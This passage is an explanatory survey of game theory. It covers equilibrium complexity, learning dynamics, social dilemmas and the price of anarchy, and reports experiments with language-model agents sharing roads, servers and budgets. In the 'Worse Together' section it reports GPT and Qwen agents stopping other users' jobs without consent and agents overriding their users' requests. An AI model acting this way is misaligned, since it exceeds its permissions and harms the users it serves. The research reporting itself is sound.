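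Both results depend on the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD. In 2026 preprints, OpenAI and Claude, Anthropic's model, each reported refuting the original exponential time hypothesis, which concerns logical formulas. But Deng and colleagues note that the reported algorithms save only polylogarithmic factors in the exponent, and that the PPAD version already allows savings of that size.

Golowich also assumed the PCP for PPAD conjecture. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) describes it as the claim that a certain PPAD problem stays hard even if a solution may violate a small fixed share of its constraints. OpenAI has announced a proof of it. If the proof is correct, Golowich's result needs one fewer assumption. A proof that P equals NP would also make PPAD problems easy. P versus NP was still open in December 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy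 Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) called it the biggest open problem in mathematics.

### How simple learners cycle

Economists have often replied that players do not need to compute an equilibrium because they will reach one by trial and error. Matching pennies shows why this is doubtful. Row wants the coins to match, and Column wants them to differ. Suppose each player expects the other to repeat their last move and plays the best response to it.

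If both start with heads, Row wins and stays with heads, while Column switches to tails. Column wins the second round, so Row switches to tails. Both now show tails, so Row wins the third round and Column goes back to heads. Column wins the fourth, Row goes back to heads, and the fifth round is the same as the first. Each player shows heads half the time, as in equilibrium, and the average score is 0. But the play is predictable, and anyone who knew the pattern could beat either player in every round.

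More cautious learners do not necessarily do better. Suppose each player adjusts their probability of heads a little in whichever direction would have raised their expected payoff. Let x be Row's probability of heads minus 1/2, and y be Column's. Row gains from more heads when Column favours heads, and Column gains from fewer heads when Row favours them. With a step size of k, the rule is

`x_new = x + k·y,  y_new = y − k·x`

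The table follows the learners with k = 0.5, starting from a point where only Row is away from equilibrium.

| Round | Row's probability of heads | Column's probability of heads | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², grows by a factor of 1 + k² each round, so the players spiral outwards until one of them reaches a probability of 0 or 1. Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance.

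### What no-regret learning reaches

A player's regret for an action is how much more that action would have earned than the player's actual choices, if the player had used it in every round and the others had still played as they did. Over T rounds, if the player chose a_t and the others chose b_t, the average regret is

`R = max_a (1/T) Σ_t [u(a, b_t) − u(a_t, b_t)]`

A learning rule is no-regret if the average regret of a player who uses it falls to zero or below over time, whatever the other players do. James Hannan showed in 1957 that such rules exist. In one simple rule, regret matching, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to that action's regret so far, ignoring actions with negative regret. The player needs to know only their own payoffs and what the others did.

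If every player learns in this way, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions in which no player could gain by committing to a single action before being told their own part. Correlated equilibrium is a stricter condition, because players must also have no reason to depart from their part after hearing it.

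Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between a coarse correlated equilibrium and a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator picks rock, paper or scissors at random and tells both players to use it, so every round is a tie. A player who committed to any one action in advance would win, lose and tie equally often, which is no better on average than following the mediator. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to use rock knows that the other was told the same and would switch to paper. Some learning rules avoid a stricter form of regret, which measures how much a player would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it was played. When all players use such rules, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

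In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategies of no-regret learners approach a Nash equilibrium, even if their current strategies keep cycling. Developers of strong poker programs have relied on this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player would have earned exactly 1 more by defecting in each round where they cooperated, so their average regret equals the share of rounds they cooperated in. No-regret learners must therefore end up defecting almost always. Regret is calculated with the other player's moves held fixed, so it doesn't account for retaliation. If Flood and Dresher's players had minimised regret, they would have earned less than they did.

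The method also has computational limits in Markov games, where players' actions change the situation they face next. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) gives a quasi-polynomial algorithm for the coarse correlated equilibria that independent learners would produce in these games, and shows that a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely to exist.

### Limits on every learning rule

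Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth, uncoupled learning rule that responds only to current play can guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium in all games. They called a rule uncoupled if the way a player adjusts does not depend on the other players' payoffs. Most practical learning rules are uncoupled, since an agent rarely knows its competitors' payoffs.

To see why, suppose Column is already mixing half and half in matching pennies. Row is then indifferent between heads and tails, and Row's equilibrium probability of heads depends only on Column's payoffs. Changing those payoffs could make it 0.6 instead of 0.5, even with Row's payoffs unchanged. An uncoupled rule must leave Row's probability alone in the game where it is the equilibrium one, and since the rule cannot distinguish between these games, it must do the same in all of them. It therefore does not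 move Row back towards the equilibrium of the game actually being played. The same holds for every player, which implies mathematically that an equilibrium of this kind cannot attract play from every direction.

Rules that randomise and remember some past play can be exceptions to this result, as Hart and Mas-Colell later showed. They search more or less at random until no agent can gain by changing its strategy, which can take very long in large games.

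In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023), Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues dropped the restriction to uncoupled rules. They proved that for some games no rule for adjusting strategies, whatever information it uses, converges to exactly the game's Nash equilibria under their definition of convergence. They concluded that Nash equilibrium is an incomplete description of what agents may do in the long run.

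Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that that theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. The theorem uses a demanding definition of convergence, and its counterexample is a game with three actions per player whose payoffs contain numerical coincidences that almost no game has. Convergent rules do exist for games without such coincidences. The simplest one picks an equilibrium and moves the players straight towards it, so a single step is as hard as computing an equilibrium.

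Biggar and colleagues conjecture that, in general, if a rule always converges to an equilibrium and each of its steps can be computed in polynomial time, then P equals PPAD. They have proved versions of this for particular families of rules, but the full conjecture is open. It would be a surprisingly strong result, because a rule with easy steps could still need exponentially many of them without contradicting the hardness of computing an equilibrium.

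In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, two of the same researchers, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), had earlier proposed a different description of the outcome of learning, based on sets of strategies to which learners can keep returning if they are allowed arbitrarily small nudges along the way. If the learners circle around an equilibrium, such a set includes the circle as well as the equilibrium.

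### Bayesian learners and the grain of truth

However, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who form beliefs about each other's whole strategies can learn to play an equilibrium of a repeated game. Each player starts with a probability distribution over the strategies the others might be using, updates it by Bayes' rule after every round, and always chooses what is best in the long run given those beliefs. The result requires each player's initial beliefs to contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using. The players then learn to predict each other accurately, and their play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium.

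The cycling players in matching pennies do not meet this condition. Each is certain that the other will repeat their last move, which is wrong every second round, and neither considers that the other might be adjusting too.

John Nachbar argued in 1997 that the condition is very hard to meet. To be prepared for many kinds of opponent, a player needs beliefs that cover a wide range of strategies. But Nachbar showed that in many games, the best response to such broad beliefs is not among the strategies they cover. If both players reason this way, each ends up doing something the other gave no weight to. In matching pennies, for instance, two players using deterministic strategies cannot both learn to predict each other, because only one of them can win each round.

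A Bayesian agent that considers every computable opponent cannot itself be computable, so it is not among the opponents it considers. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein offered a solution in 2016 that uses a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what a program will probably output, even when that program consults the same oracle.

The oracle avoids paradox by answering at random in borderline cases. Otherwise, a program could query the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite. If the oracle answers with a fair coin toss, this program outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, which is consistent with the oracle's answer. A fixed-point argument like Nash's proves that there is an oracle that answers all such queries consistently.

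Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein then considered the class of all strategies that programs with access to the oracle can carry out. This class includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. Agents with these beliefs therefore have a grain of truth about one another. To reach equilibrium, they also have to explore enough, which a Bayesian agent with unlucky beliefs may not do. The three proved that agents who regularly pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by their beliefs, and act for a while as if it were true converge to approximate Nash equilibria, even in unknown environments.

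This answers Nachbar's objection in principle, but no program can implement a reflective oracle exactly. A program can only approach the oracle's answers, given unlimited time. Reflective oracles also matter for embedded Bayesian agents, which treat themselves as part of the world they predict.

### Language-model agents on shared roads and servers

Agents built on language models use none of these rules explicitly, and recent experiments show that they can miss even a simple equilibrium. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads every day. If n agents took a road, the trip took 20 + 80n/50 minutes. With 25 agents on each road, every trip takes 60 minutes and a lone switcher would need 61.6, so an even split is an equilibrium. It also gives the lowest average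 travel time, so any extra delay comes from missing the equilibrium, not from inefficiency in the equilibrium itself, which is what the price of anarchy measures.

Every agent saw which road it had taken and its travel time on each of the previous five days. The researchers varied what other information the agents received and ran each version ten times, for 60 rounds per run.

| Daily message to all agents | Typical mean travel time |
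|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| The name of yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes |

With no message, nearly all the agents changed roads every morning, much like players who best-respond to the last move in matching pennies. With the warning, about 96% stayed on the same crowded road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. When 47 agents shared one road, the trip took 95.2 minutes, and day after day any one of them could have cut it to 26.4 by switching alone. The researchers continued all ten runs to round 100, and the crowding persisted in every group.

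The agents did much worse than equilibrium play, and even worse than coin tosses, which would have averaged 60.8 minutes. In one run, 89% of the reasons they gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. The worry was sensible, but it could not stay true for long if every agent shared it, and the agents did not correct it with experience. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning lowered the average only to 86 minutes.

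How far this generalises is uncertain. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents also became less willing to follow the tip after the warning, but they did not lock onto one road. The GPT agents did not fully lock in either when the researchers turned on the model's reasoning. Twelve groups of people stayed close to an even split between the roads. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, and they averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

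*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, November 2026), by the same team, reports a related failure. Sixteen agents each had one job to complete on either of two servers before a deadline. Server A was down at first and then recovered, but the shared status report still listed it as unavailable. In one test, the researchers fixed the early rounds so that nine jobs were left for the last round, when A could process six and B two. Some groups also saw a record of a job that had succeeded on A.

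With the record, Claude Haiku 5.5 agents missed 19% of all deadlines instead of 30%. But in all 24 groups that saw it, all nine remaining agents chose A, so three jobs failed while B went unused. This was not an equilibrium either, because an agent had a 6 in 9 chance of success on A and would have been certain to succeed on B. If seven agents had chosen A and two B, eight jobs would have been completed and no agent could have gained by switching. All five models tested left some capacity unused.

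Part of the problem is that copies of one model with identical prompts can choose differently only by chance. The researchers therefore gave each agent a number, without explaining what it was for. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups with different numbers spread out more and completed more jobs than groups in which every agent had the same number. The private numbers helped the agents take different actions, like the traffic signal in a correlated equilibrium.

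### Whether equilibrium is the right goal

In 2007, Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager questioned whether researchers who build learning agents should aim for equilibrium. Much of the field then judged a learning rule by whether it converged to a Nash equilibrium when copies of it played each other. The three argued that this test often lacked a clear purpose. Convergence matters for computing an equilibrium or finding out which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another. But the designer of a single agent wants a high payoff against the opponents the agent will meet, and an equilibrium strategy may not provide it.

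Powers and Shoham had proposed more direct criteria for learning agents in 2005. An agent should do nearly as well as a best response against a chosen class of opponents, get at least close to its maximin value against any other opponent, and do well against copies of itself. These criteria are easier to justify to the agent's owner than convergence, but someone still has to choose the class of opponents.

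The road experiment supports their argument in one respect. An agent on the crowded road could have saved over an hour by taking the other road, without computing an equilibrium or waiting for the group to learn one. But if the same designer had given this advice to all 50 agents at once, they would have crowded the other road instead.

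## How incentives to deviate lead to outcomes that are worse for everyone

In the road experiment, an agent on the crowded road could have saved over an hour by switching roads on its own. In a bad equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own choice, even though all of them would do better if they changed their choices together. This happens because players choose whether to deviate based on their own gain, without considering the harm to others.

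### What a deviator leaves out of the calculation

Suppose both players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so each gets 2. If Row defects, Row's payoff rises by 1 and Column's falls by 2, so the total drops from 4 to 3. Nash's definition compares only Row's own payoffs, 3 against 2, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Column has the same incentive to defect. If both defect, each gains 1 from their own defection and loses 2 from the other's, which leaves both with 1.

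Economists call an effect on other people that the chooser does not bear an externality. When player i changes strategy,

`change in total payoff = change in u_i + changes in everyone else's payoffs`

A self-interested player considers only their own gain from deviating, not the effect on the other players. If the others together lose more than the player gains, the deviation lowers the total payoff. One such deviation benefits the player who makes it and harms the others. Everyone ends up worse off when all the players deviate and each loses more from the others' deviations than they gain from their own.

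The players stay in mutual defection for the same reason. Switching to cooperation would lose a player 1 and gain the other player 2, raising the total from 2 to 3, but a player deciding whether to switch considers only their own loss.

### Why promises do not help and nobody can leave alone

A promise to cooperate doesn't change the two players' payoffs, so defection is still the dominant strategy, whether or not Row believes Column. In a stag hunt, by contrast, an agreement to hunt the stag can hold if the hunters trust each other.

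An enforceable promise would be different because breaking it would bring a penalty. Contracts and repeated play can give players an incentive to keep their promises, but they do so by changing the game.

A single player cannot fix this by setting an example, because a lone cooperator gets 0. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this penalty in *CoopEval*, where six language models played four one-shot dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here. They told each model to maximise its own points. The five newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

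The researchers rescaled the payoffs so that 0 stood for everyone defecting and 1 for everyone cooperating. GPT-4o averaged −0.13, worse than if everyone had defected, while the other models averaged between 0.09 and 0.14. The researchers then simulated a population of users who gradually switched to models with higher payoffs. By the end, no users were left on GPT-4o, and the average payoff had fallen from 0.07 to 0.02 even though each user had switched to a model that was doing better.

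### The public goods game

The public goods game extends the problem to any number of players. Each of n players has 1 point and either contributes it to a common pool or keeps it. The pool grows by a multiplier r, and all the players share it equally, including those who gave nothing. With c equal to 1 for contributing and 0 for keeping,

`u_i = 1 − c_i + (r/n)(c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n)`

A player who contributes gives up 1 point and gets r/n back, for a net loss of 1 − r/n, while the group gains r − 1. If r is between 1 and n, contributing therefore hurts the player but helps the group. Keeping the point is the dominant strategy, even though everyone would get r if all contributed and only 1 if nobody did. If r is below 1, contributing reduces the group's total. If r is above n, a contributor gets back more than 1 point, so the dilemma disappears.

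Tewolde and colleagues use three players and a multiplier of 1.5, as does *The Memory Curse* (2026), another study of language models. Each contributed point becomes 1.5 points, or 0.5 for each player.

| Number of other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

A player who keeps the point gets 0.5 more in every row. The only equilibrium is therefore for all three to keep their points and get 1 each, although they could have had 1.5 each.

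Two players could not improve on this equilibrium by themselves, even if they trusted each other completely. If they both contributed and the third did not, they would get 1 each, the same as in the equilibrium, and the third would get 2. In general, k contributors receive rk/n each, which is more than 1 only if k is greater than n/r. In a group of 100 with the same multiplier, at least 67 players would have to contribute before the contributors did better than in the equilibrium.

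The temptation to stop contributing also grows with the size of the group. With three players, a contributor could gain 0.5 by stopping. With 100 players, the gain is 0.985, because a contributor gets back only 0.015 of each point. This assumes the multiplier stays the same as the group grows, which is reasonable when the players divide a fixed benefit. A benefit everyone can enjoy in full, such as an accurate shared database, may be worth more in total to a larger group.

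The Prisoner's Dilemma is a public goods game. With two players and a multiplier of 4/3, the possible payoffs are 2/3, 1, 4/3 and 5/3, which have the same order and even spacing as 0, 1, 2 and 3.

### The stag hunt, where the obstacle is risk

*An Application of Evolutionary Game Theory to Social Dilemmas* defines a social dilemma as any game with an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other outcome. This definition covers both the stag hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the two games pose different difficulties.

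In the Stag Hunt, if two hunters are after the stag and one leaves for a hare, the partner's payoff falls by 2. Defecting on a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma does the same damage. But the defector gains by it, while the hunter who leaves loses 1, so a self-interested hunter has no reason to leave as long as the partner is hunting the stag.

Uncertainty about each other may keep hunters out of the stag equilibrium. With two hunters, hunting stag is worthwhile for each only if the other is at least 50% likely to take part, and the risk rises quickly with the size of the party. Suppose it takes ten hunters to catch the stag, the payoffs stay the same, and the hunters decide independently. Each must then think that every one of the other nine is about 93% likely to take part, because the chance that all nine do is 0.93⁹, or just over 50%.

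Good information can solve this problem in the stag hunt, because a hunter who sees that the partner is still following the stag does best to follow it too. It doesn't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who sees the other cooperating still does better by defecting, for a payoff of 3.

Agents can fail in the stag hunt without any temptation to exploit each other. Tewolde and colleagues included the game as a check and found that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the stag.

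### The Traveler's Dilemma and nearly aligned agents

A serious loss can occur without a serious conflict of interest. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), a research agenda on how AI agents might come to cooperate, gives an example. Two AI agents each provide one part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7 for their part. The overall quality of the service is the lower of the two numbers, and users care only about this.

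Each agent cares about it too, but also gets a small bonus for being the one with the lower number. The bonus is 4, and the agents split it if they choose the same quality:

`u_i = min(q_1, q_2) + 4 if q_i is lower, + 2 if they are equal, + 0 if q_i is higher`

If both agents choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. If one agent drops to 6 while the other stays at 7, it gets 6 + 4 = 10. An agent gains from the same one-step drop whenever both are at the same level above 0.

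| Quality both agents choose | Payoff to each | Payoff to an agent that goes one lower | Payoff to the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | Not possible | Not possible |

Each undercut lowers the overall quality by 1 and raises the undercutter's share of the bonus by 2, for a net gain of 1. The other agent loses 3 and the users lose 1. When one agent drops from 7 to 6, the other has the same reason to drop to 5, and this continues until both reach 0. Neither can go lower, and an agent that went higher would get 0 instead of 2. Both agents choosing 0 is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both would be far better off at 7.

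The argument holds even if the agents do not take turns. Quality 7 is never a best response. If the other agent might choose 7, 6 is better, and if the other agent is certain to choose less, matching its highest likely choice is better. A rational agent therefore rules out 7, and if it knows the other agent will do the same, it can rule out 6 by the same reasoning, then 5, until only 0 remains. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms that consider only the learner's own payoff would also end up at 0.

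They conclude that aligning each agent with human goals is not enough to align the system the agents form. The example supports this, but only because the agents can earn a small bonus. Without it, both agents would want the highest overall quality, and choosing 7 could never hurt either of them. With it, an agent gains by undercutting the other by one step whenever half the bonus is larger than the step. A bonus of 1 would be too small in this game but large enough if the agents could adjust quality in steps of 0.1. With fine enough steps, an arbitrarily small conflict of interest can therefore bring quality down from the highest level to the lowest.

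The game is a version of the Traveler's Dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu published in 1994. *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* describes the original, in which two players each claim an amount from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets 2 more and the higher claimant 2 less. In equilibrium, both claim 2. The paper calls the chain of undercutting that leads there the "stairway to hell".

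In the traveler's dilemma, people often do not undercut each other all the way down to the equilibrium, which is the lowest allowed claim. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* discusses an experiment in which players could claim from 180 to 300. When the bonus was small, about 80% claimed at least 290. When it was large, about 80% claimed the minimum. In another experiment, 38 of 45 game theorists claimed between 90 and 100. The size of the bonus does not change the equilibrium, but Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2014) cites a 1999 study by Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt in which claims approached the equilibrium only when the bonus was high.

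A high claim makes sense for a player who expects others to make high claims. Against someone who claims 100, a claim of 99 earns 101, while the equilibrium claim of 2 earns only 4. Conitzer and Oesterheld's example is most striking when the bonus is tiny compared with the range of qualities, but the human evidence suggests that this is also when people are least likely to reason all the way down to the lowest choice. Artificial agents may do worse. In a version with claims from 2 to 5 and a bonus of 2, the newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested again failed to cooperate, although that bonus is large for such a narrow range.

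### Measuring the loss

The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed the ratio, and Papadimitriou named it. A ratio of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium has the lowest possible total cost. Calculating the ratio requires adding costs across players. Standard payoffs can't be added this way, so researchers usually apply the ratio where costs have a common unit, such as travel time.

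The economist Arthur Pigou described a simple example in 1920. Many drivers want to get from one town to another by one of two roads. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) explains that the narrow road is never slower than the wide one and is faster if anyone stays off it. In equilibrium, all the drivers take the narrow road, and each trip takes 1 hour.

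A planner who could assign drivers to roads would look for the x that minimises the average travel time,

`T(x) = x·x + (1 − x)·1 = x² − x + 1`

The average is lowest at x = 1/2, where its slope, 2x − 1, is zero and the average is 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3. Half the drivers would take the wide road and still spend an hour, while the other half would get through in 30 minutes, so nobody would be worse off than in the equilibrium.

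The drivers miss this outcome because of an externality. A driver who joins the narrow road spends x hours on it and also slows down everyone already there, which adds another x hours in total. The full cost of the trip is 2x, but the driver compares only x with the 1 hour on the wide road. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, give the general rule. If a road takes ℓ(x) hours when x drivers use it, one more driver adds

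`ℓ(x) + x·ℓ'(x)`

to the total, and a selfish driver ignores the second term. If drivers felt both terms, their equilibrium would be the best possible assignment, as long as total travel time rises at an increasing rate with traffic.

Roughgarden and Tardos prove that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio in any network, however large and with any number of starting points and destinations, if each road's travel time is linear, of the form ax + b. Their proof compares the equilibrium with the same pattern of traffic at half the volume:

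1. At half the volume, one more driver adds 2a(x/2) + b = ax + b to the total, which is exactly the travel time that drivers face in the full equilibrium. Equilibrium drivers are already on the routes where this figure is lowest, so the halved pattern is the best way to route half the traffic.
2. Halving the traffic cuts the part of the total cost that comes from congestion, ax², to a quarter, and the rest, bx, to a half. The halved pattern therefore costs at least 1/4 as much as the equilibrium.
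3. Routing the other half costs at least as much per driver as the equilibrium travel time, because the cost of an additional driver does not fall as traffic grows. This adds at least 1/2 of the equilibrium cost.

Any routing of the full traffic therefore has a total travel time at least 3/4 that of the equilibrium. In Pigou's example, the two parts are exactly 1/4 and 1/2.

The ratio of the average travel time at equilibrium to the best possible average depends on how steeply travel times rise with traffic. If the narrow road takes x to the power p hours instead of x, each driver still takes 1 hour at equilibrium. But when p is large, diverting a few drivers makes the narrow road almost instantaneous for the rest, so the best possible average approaches 0 and the ratio has no upper limit. For the fourth-power functions common in transport planning, Roughgarden puts the worst ratio at about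 2.15. Roughgarden and Tardos also showed that, as long as travel times do not fall as traffic grows, the total travel time at equilibrium is never more than that of the best possible routing of twice as much traffic.

These figures apply when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. If a few agents each send one unit along a single route, the worst ratio for linear travel times rises to 2.5, which is the more relevant figure when a few large agents share a network.

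### Braess's paradox

A new option can never hurt a single decision-maker who chooses well, since they can ignore it, but it can make everyone in a group of players worse off. The mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered this in road networks in 1968.

Suppose drivers can go from S to T by way of V or W. The roads from S to V and from W to T each take x hours, where x is the share of drivers on that road. The roads from V to T and from S to W each take 1 hour regardless of traffic. Each route has one road of each kind, so drivers split evenly between the routes and every trip takes 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 hours. This is also the lowest possible average.

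Now the city builds a road from V to W that takes no time to cross. A driver who goes from S to V to W to T uses both congestible roads and skips both slow ones. While the others still split evenly, this trip takes only 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 hour, so drivers begin to switch. Each driver who switches adds traffic to a road that other drivers need. In the new equilibrium everyone takes the new route, and the trip takes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 hours. No driver can shorten the trip by switching alone, because either old route now also takes 1 + 1 = 2 hours.

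Every driver has lost half an hour and would be glad to see the new road closed. This is the largest loss that the 4/3 bound allows, but losses can be much larger when travel times rise more steeply with traffic and networks are bigger. Roughgarden constructs a network with ten junctions in which closing four roads would cut everyone's travel time to a fifth. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can detect the problem in general.

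The effect also occurs outside traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a mechanical version by Cohen and Horowitz, in which a weight hangs from two springs joined by a taut string, with two slack strings alongside. Cutting the taut string makes the weight rise. For designers of agents, the paradox means that a new capability can be useful to each agent that has it and still leave all of them worse off.

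### How common inefficient equilibria are

Dubey (1986), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, proved that inefficiency like that in these examples is the normal case in a large class of games, where players choose from continuous ranges and their payoffs change smoothly with the choices. In almost all such games, if no player's equilibrium choice is at an extreme point of their range, the equilibrium is Pareto-dominated, and some change in the players' choices would help them all.

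An example in the style of Dubey's 1983 working paper shows how incentives to deviate can leave everyone worse off. Two agents share an office. One sets the heating and the other the lighting, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The first prefers heating at 0.2 and lighting at 0.4, while the second prefers 0.6 and 0.8. Each agent's loss is the squared distance between the actual settings and its preferred ones. Each minimizes its loss by setting its own control to the level it prefers, so the equilibrium is heating at 0.2 and lighting at 0.8, which gives both a loss of 0.16. With heating at 0.4 and lighting at 0.6, both would have a loss of only 0.08.

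In equilibrium, the first agent has set the heating at a level where a small change barely affects its own outcome. Moving it from 0.2 to 0.21 would leave that agent worse off by 0.0001, but the second agent, which does not control the heating, would be better off by 0.0079. The second agent could adjust the lighting in return, giving up 0.0001 to benefit the first agent by 0.0079. Such trades are available whenever a small change to a player's equilibrium choice barely affects that player but still matters to others.

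In games with finitely many actions, the extreme points are pure strategies, so in almost all of these games an equilibrium in which every player randomises is inefficient. In the stag hunt, for example, the mixed equilibrium gives each hunter 1 instead of 2. Matching pennies is an exception because one player's gain is always the other's loss, but a slight change to the payoffs could make its equilibrium inefficient. A pure equilibrium can be efficient or inefficient, and the stag hunt has one of each. The theorem also gives no estimate of the loss, which may be too small to matter in many games.

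### One agent for everyone or one agent each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when people who share a resource each send their own AI agent. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: a computing budget for researchers, a queue for merging code before a release, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. In each scenario, they compared a single agent serving all the users with a team of agents that each served one user and could message the others. They used up to five models per setting. The table gives the average results for the two Claude models in three of the settings.

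| Setting and score | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

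In the fourth setting, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. Teams that could not send messages did even worse with the computing budget, reaching 7% and 2% of the best possible value.

These gaps are not prices of anarchy. The single agent saw every user's request and had a reason to care about all of them, so it differed from the teams in both information and incentives. It is also unclear whether the teams were in equilibrium. If an agent could have served its own user better by acting differently while the others acted as they did, its team was not in equilibrium, and its incentives were not what stopped it. Paliskara and colleagues did not calculate this, but their records of the agents' actions allow a rough judgement.

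The clinic's failures came from poor coordination and poor judgement. The calendar was full, so the clinic could fit in an urgent patient only by moving a routine appointment. A selfish agent would have pushed for that. Instead, Sonnet 5's agents often offered a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department, and Opus 5's agents often booked a later day to avoid displacing anyone. In most of Opus 5's failures where the facts arrived over several calls, at least one agent eventually had all the information it needed. When the researchers told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both rates were higher than those of the single agents, which had not received these instructions.

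Most of the trouble with group orders also came from communication. The user's request was nearly always delivered to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before the message entered its context. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's previously failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block. Agents also overrode the user's request in most runs. Self-interest cannot explain all of these overrides, because some requests were to pay more than an even share so that the others could pay less.

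The computing budget comes closest to a public goods game. In one scenario, all the jobs started automatically and together needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. An agent that stopped its less important jobs would free tokens for everyone but might get little back for its own user. Incentives do not explain everything here either, though. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Low scores also went with heavy spending on jobs that never finished, which helped no user.

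GPT and Qwen agents did the opposite, shutting down or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run. This is the clearest case of agents acting at others' expense, yet runs in which it happened usually had higher group scores. When too many jobs draw on a budget, stopping some of them helps the group, even if the agent that stops them has no right to do so.

Adding a team leader with no jobs of its own raised scores for the Claude teams at every team size, even when the leader could only give advice. This suggests that the teams lacked someone to set priorities. But the researchers also changed the users' instructions to tell the agents to follow the leader's decisions. Agents that served only their own users might have ignored the advice.

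The merge queue raises the same doubt. Four users each wanted their code merged before the deadline, but there wasn't time for all four. Once the researchers told Opus 5's agents the order of importance, the team did about as well without a leader as with one, reaching roughly 97% of the best possible value. The agents had lacked a shared ranking, and they were willing to follow one. Their working notes already included an instruction to let the least important change wait. An agent that cared only about merging its own user's code would have had no reason to give up its place, even if it knew the full ranking.

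## Changing the game so that cooperation is an equilibrium

An agent that cares only about its own user will still give up its place in a queue if the rules make doing so benefit that user. Game theorists usually apply the same reasoning to the Prisoner's Dilemma. They argue that Nash's concept is sound and that both players defect because the payoffs reward it. They recommend that anyone who dislikes this result change the game to make cooperation a best response.

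Changing the game has a practical advantage over building kinder agents. Tewolde and colleagues point out that prompting or training a model to be prosocial works only if its users and makers choose to do so. In their simulated population, users abandoned the one model that often cooperated. If the rules make cooperation profitable, the same competition for payoffs should favour cooperation.

Having the players move in turn is not enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. Suppose Row moves first in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Column sees the move. Column still does better by defecting, whatever Row has done. Row foresees this and defects too. The philosopher David Hume described a similar problem, in which two farmers' corn ripens on different days, so one has to help first and trust the other to return the favour.

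### Repetition and the threat of retaliation

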